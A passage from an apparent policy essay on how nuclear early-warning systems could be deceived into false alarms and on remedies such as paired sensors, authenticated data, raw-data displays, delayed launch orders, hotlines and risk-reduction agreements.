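Without better measurements, a state has to decide whether it fears a false alarm or a missed attack more. A state whose submarines would survive can tolerate a late or missed warning, but one that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack cannot. Horowitz and colleagues expect states in the second position to be the most willing to accept risky automation. The states with the strongest reason to keep their warning thresholds low are therefore likely to trust the software most.

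### Sensors that are hard to deceive together

A rule that two sensors must agree also favours a rival that wants to hide. If a deceiver has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each sensor, and the two chances are independent, the results are:

| Rule for raising a warning | Chance of faking an attack | Chance of hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, which must report an attack | 10% | 10% |
| Two sensors, and either is enough | 19% | 1% |
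| Two sensors, and both must agree | 1% | 19% |

The rule is still worthwhile for a state that can wait, since it cuts the risk of a faked attack tenfold and roughly doubles the risk of a hidden one. But the gain disappears if one trick fools both sensors, as the earlier spoofing example showed. Sensors therefore need to differ in more than the physical effect they measure. If they share processing software, a supplier or a communications link, an intruder may be able to fool both by corrupting only the shared part.

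The United States has a third kind of evidence. According to Hayes, its satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions and send the data to the same strategic warning users by a separate route. Faking an explosion convincingly would probably be much harder than faking a launch. This evidence would be very valuable to a leader who is prepared to wait, but it arrives only after the first weapon has exploded, which is too late for a leader who wants to launch before impact.

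The 2011 instruction that Hayes examined also describes how warning data reaches the centre that combines it. To help messages get through, the system sends them by a fast everyday route and, in parallel, by a slower one built to survive an attack. A computer deletes the second copy when it arrives. Comparing the copies before deleting one would also reveal tampering on a single route, but not a spoofed sensor, because both copies would carry the same false reading.

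### Authenticated data

Cryptography can protect the links between sensors and command centres. The sending equipment uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver checks the code before accepting the message. The check fails if somebody without the key forges or alters a message.

Authenticating warning messages would have caught some past false alarms. In 1979 simulated data reached live screens, and a display that accepted only messages signed by a real sensor would have rejected them. In 1980 a faulty circuit changed zeros to twos, and a code computed before the message reached that circuit would have exposed the change.

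Authentication proves where a message came from, but not whether the sensor was right. If a satellite detects a false heat source, its report will still have a valid signature. An intruder who steals the signing key, or controls the computer that signs messages, can produce false messages that pass every check. Adding authentication to old equipment may also be expensive. When a check fails during a real attack, perhaps because a key has expired or interference has damaged the message, the receiver has to choose between ignoring a true warning and accepting an unverified one.

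### "Flash" or "launch"

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) opens with a fictional sergeant at the Colorado ground station in 2028. He used to check each warning against the raw data, but new software has made that data inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to report, and his screen shows only that a missile is coming.

Operators who read radar data judge for themselves whether a missile is there, but an algorithm that reads the data may give them only a verdict on whether an attack is in progress. Falcone and colleagues argue that people then trust the algorithm too much, because it will correctly report "no attack" day after day. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since missile warning began, so a long run of correct answers is very weak evidence that the algorithm will be right when it reports an attack.

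Warning displays could show what the sensors measured instead of an interpretation. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's screen showed "launch". A display reading "Five infrared flashes, no radar track" would have been accurate and would have left Petrov to judge what the flashes were.

Under the American instruction for regional warning, the missile warning centre is to give troops a "worst case" scenario while identifying information it knows to be false. That is reasonable for soldiers who lose little by taking shelter unnecessarily, but it would be a bad practice for nuclear warning.

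Displays of this sort require more skill and time from officers, and nobody can read the raw data on several hundred objects in two minutes. A sensible compromise is to show the measurements first, labelled with the sensors that made them, and put the software's assessment underneath. Software can also recover some of the time. Horowitz and colleagues think that well-used automation could process information faster and give decision-makers more time in a crisis, provided that nobody uses that time to launch sooner.

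Showing officers the measured data protects best against adversarial examples, which may fool only the software. It does little against a false flash with every property of a real one, because that will look like a launch to them too.

### Forces that can wait

No classifier or display will catch every deception, so the response to a successful one also matters. Schelling's argument for weapons that can survive an attack and be fired later applies especially to the United States. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that U.S. submarines could destroy any likely adversary even if every silo and bomber were lost. Several separate communications systems connect the submarines to the president or a successor.

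Even the silos may be less vulnerable than advocates of launching on warning assume. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it. The ratio would rise because Russia would have emptied many of its own silos in the attack, and the United States would not need to target those.

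Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, wanted to remove both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons from the president's options. He also called for a command system that could keep working through an attack, since a threat to retaliate later means little if nobody will be left to give the order. That system would probably account for most of the cost. The 2011 instruction already requires some warning equipment to keep operating through every phase of a war, with its speed and quality declining gradually.

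Critics of waiting can reply that the possibility of a prompt launch deters an attack on the silos. A rival certain that the United States would wait could destroy many silos without risking that their missiles had already been launched. But it would still face retaliation from American submarines, so waiting seems to weaken deterrence only slightly. The critics' argument is stronger for a state that has few submarines or can't communicate with them reliably.

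A state that waits before retaliating protects itself only from its own false alarms. An instigator who found that the United States would wait could try to deceive another nuclear state instead, such as China, which may be moving towards launch on warning.

### The delayed order

A president who waits risks being killed by an incoming warhead before anyone can order retaliation. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, proposed "decide under attack" to avoid this risk in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The president would respond to a warning by ordering a delayed launch. Falcone and colleagues developed the idea.

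| Response to the warning | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The country retaliates | The president has started a nuclear war |
| Wait and give no order | The president may die before giving one | Nothing happens |
| Order a delayed launch | The country retaliates even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

The president could reduce escalation from a false alarm by readying submarines and land-based missiles but leaving the bombers on the ground, as Falcone and colleagues suggest. Keeping the bombers grounded matters if the instigator has also alarmed the other side, whose satellites can see bombers taking off.

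They argue that the option would also deter real attacks. A rival might hope to combine a strike with a cyberattack that confuses the warning system, so that the president hesitates until it is too late. If retaliation no longer depends on a decision within minutes, causing that confusion would help the rival much less.

The plan relies on the president being able to cancel the launch order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could send convincing false signals through several systems, provoke the order, and then cut communications to block the cancellation. They think the delay makes this unlikely to succeed, and that other means of communication would remain because no warheads had landed. Their reply is fair, since the instigator would have to keep up a second, much harder operation throughout the delay. But the plan's safety still depends on how reliably a cancellation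 gets through, which outsiders cannot check.

A further objection is that an order which seems reversible is easier to give. Suppose a president would launch at once after one in 100 convincing false alarms, but would issue a delayed order after 30 in 100. If one cancellation in 100 failed, the 30 orders would lead to 0.3 mistaken launches on average, well below the one that would have happened otherwise. If one in 20 failed, they would lead to 1.5, and the reform would have made war more likely. In general, the delayed order is safer only when

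(share of false alarms that produce a delayed order) × (chance that cancellation fails) < (share that would have produced an immediate launch).

One could remove this risk by making the order lapse unless sensors confirmed a nuclear explosion. But an attacker who destroyed those sensors, or the links to them, might then prevent retaliation. The arrangement would resemble the Soviet Perimeter system, but it would act on an order from a living president.

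The effect also depends on whether the delayed order replaces the prompt one or is added as another option. Winnefeld proposes that the president be *able* to order a delayed response. Falcone and colleagues want to eliminate the old posture because they think its mere availability pressures a president to use it. If both options remain, an instigator can still hope that a frightened leader will choose the prompt one.

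A delay helps least after a real explosion disguised as someone else's attack, as in Kahn's case of the two destroyed cities, because investigators may not identify the culprit before the order takes effect.

### Hotlines and agreements

In the Shenzhen statement, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but laid out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February.

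The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures meant to prevent misunderstandings. China has far fewer such measures with Russia and barely any with the United States.

**Hotlines.** The American and Russian militaries kept an emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine, and in February 2026 they agreed to restart regular high-level talks, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has said that the hotlines between the two countries still work, according to Mail.ru's *Рябков подтвердил, что горячие линии между РФ и США продолжают работать*. Both countries also run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure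 the Kremlin that their raised defences were not aimed at Russia.

A hotline can expose a deception, as Condoleezza Rice's call to India did in 2008, but a denial alone proves little. Suppose a leader is 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming. An innocent rival would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, so a denial lowers the leader's certainty only to 59 per cent. If the rival instead does something that an attacker could manage only one time in ten, such as admitting observers or leaving its forces visibly unprepared, the leader's certainty falls to 13 per cent. A hotline is therefore most useful for arranging that sort of proof.

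Hotlines have to be trustworthy, and people have more reason to doubt them now that software can imitate a minister's voice. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still rely on hotlines when they need them most, and recommends political and technical changes.

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on accidental war comes closest to covering induced false alarms. Each side must tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies no matter who caused the interference. The agreement has no expiry date, but it binds only the United States and Russia, and it relies on a frightened government choosing to reveal that something is wrong with its warning system.

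The 1973 US-Soviet agreement on preventing nuclear war, which has unlimited duration, requires the two countries to consult urgently whenever there appears to be a risk of nuclear conflict between them, or between either of them and another state. It therefore covers a crisis that a third party has provoked. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it, doubted that it had been worth the effort. Consultation is also slow when a warning leaves only ten minutes to respond.

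Notifying other countries before missile launches prevents accidents and deprives an instigator of real launches to misrepresent. The United States and Russia notify each other before certain launches, as do China and Russia. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily notified the United States and others of its missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notification works only if the message reaches the right people. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew.

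Launch notifications give no information about a missile that does not exist. To detect a faked attack, two governments would need to compare what their sensors detect. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange data from both countries' warning systems. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up, relations later soured, and the centre has never opened. It could have been especially useful against deception by a third party, because an attack faked only on American screens would not have appeared on Russian ones. An American officer would still have had to consider that the Russians might be withholding data. A shared feed would also have given an intruder one place from which to mislead both sides.

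Hayes proposes a more modest exchange, in which nuclear states share their warning *procedures*. He regards this as a minimum for meeting the legal obligation to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. Knowing how a rival confirms a warning would help a state avoid triggering one by accident, but if the procedures leaked, they could help an instigator induce a false alarm. Sharing the confirmation rules while keeping the thresholds secret would limit that danger.

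**Pledges not to interfere.** New START prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that the other used to check compliance. That was never a general ban on tampering with warning systems, and it ended with the treaty. A new pledge would be hard to verify, because a state that finds foreign software in its network can't easily tell spying from sabotage. Even so, a pledge that two rivals kept would make it harder for a third party to provoke a war between them. In the earlier example of the notorious state, planted evidence became less convincing once that state behaved better.

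**Pledges of human control.** Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the United Nations resolution of December 2025 on human control of nuclear command systems. On the same day, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 and set up informal talks in Geneva. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons as more promising ground for agreement than other AI or nuclear questions. To help against induced false alarms, a pledge would have to cover the warning as well as the decision to launch, for instance by requiring that an officer with access to the raw data be able to reject the software's conclusion.

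### An instigator who has signed nothing

Pledges not to interfere with warning systems can't directly restrain a terrorist group or an uninvolved state that never made them, and neither can pledges of human control. Remedies inside the warned state, such as a classifier, a second sensor or a delayed order, work as well against these actors as against a rival, because they respond to the false signal regardless of who sent it. Falcone and colleagues expect faked missiles to come mainly from weaker states and terrorists, while a nuclear rival is more likely to hide real ones.

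Hotlines, the duty to report interference and shared launch data also survive, since they require only that the warned state and the blamed state talk to each other. They would help most where they are now weakest, because an instigator who could choose its victims would avoid two governments with working lines, trained staff and decades of practice at explaining themselves. The United States and China would be a better target for it. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a Chinese risk reduction centre linked to the American one, which would help to close that gap in communication without limiting any weapons.
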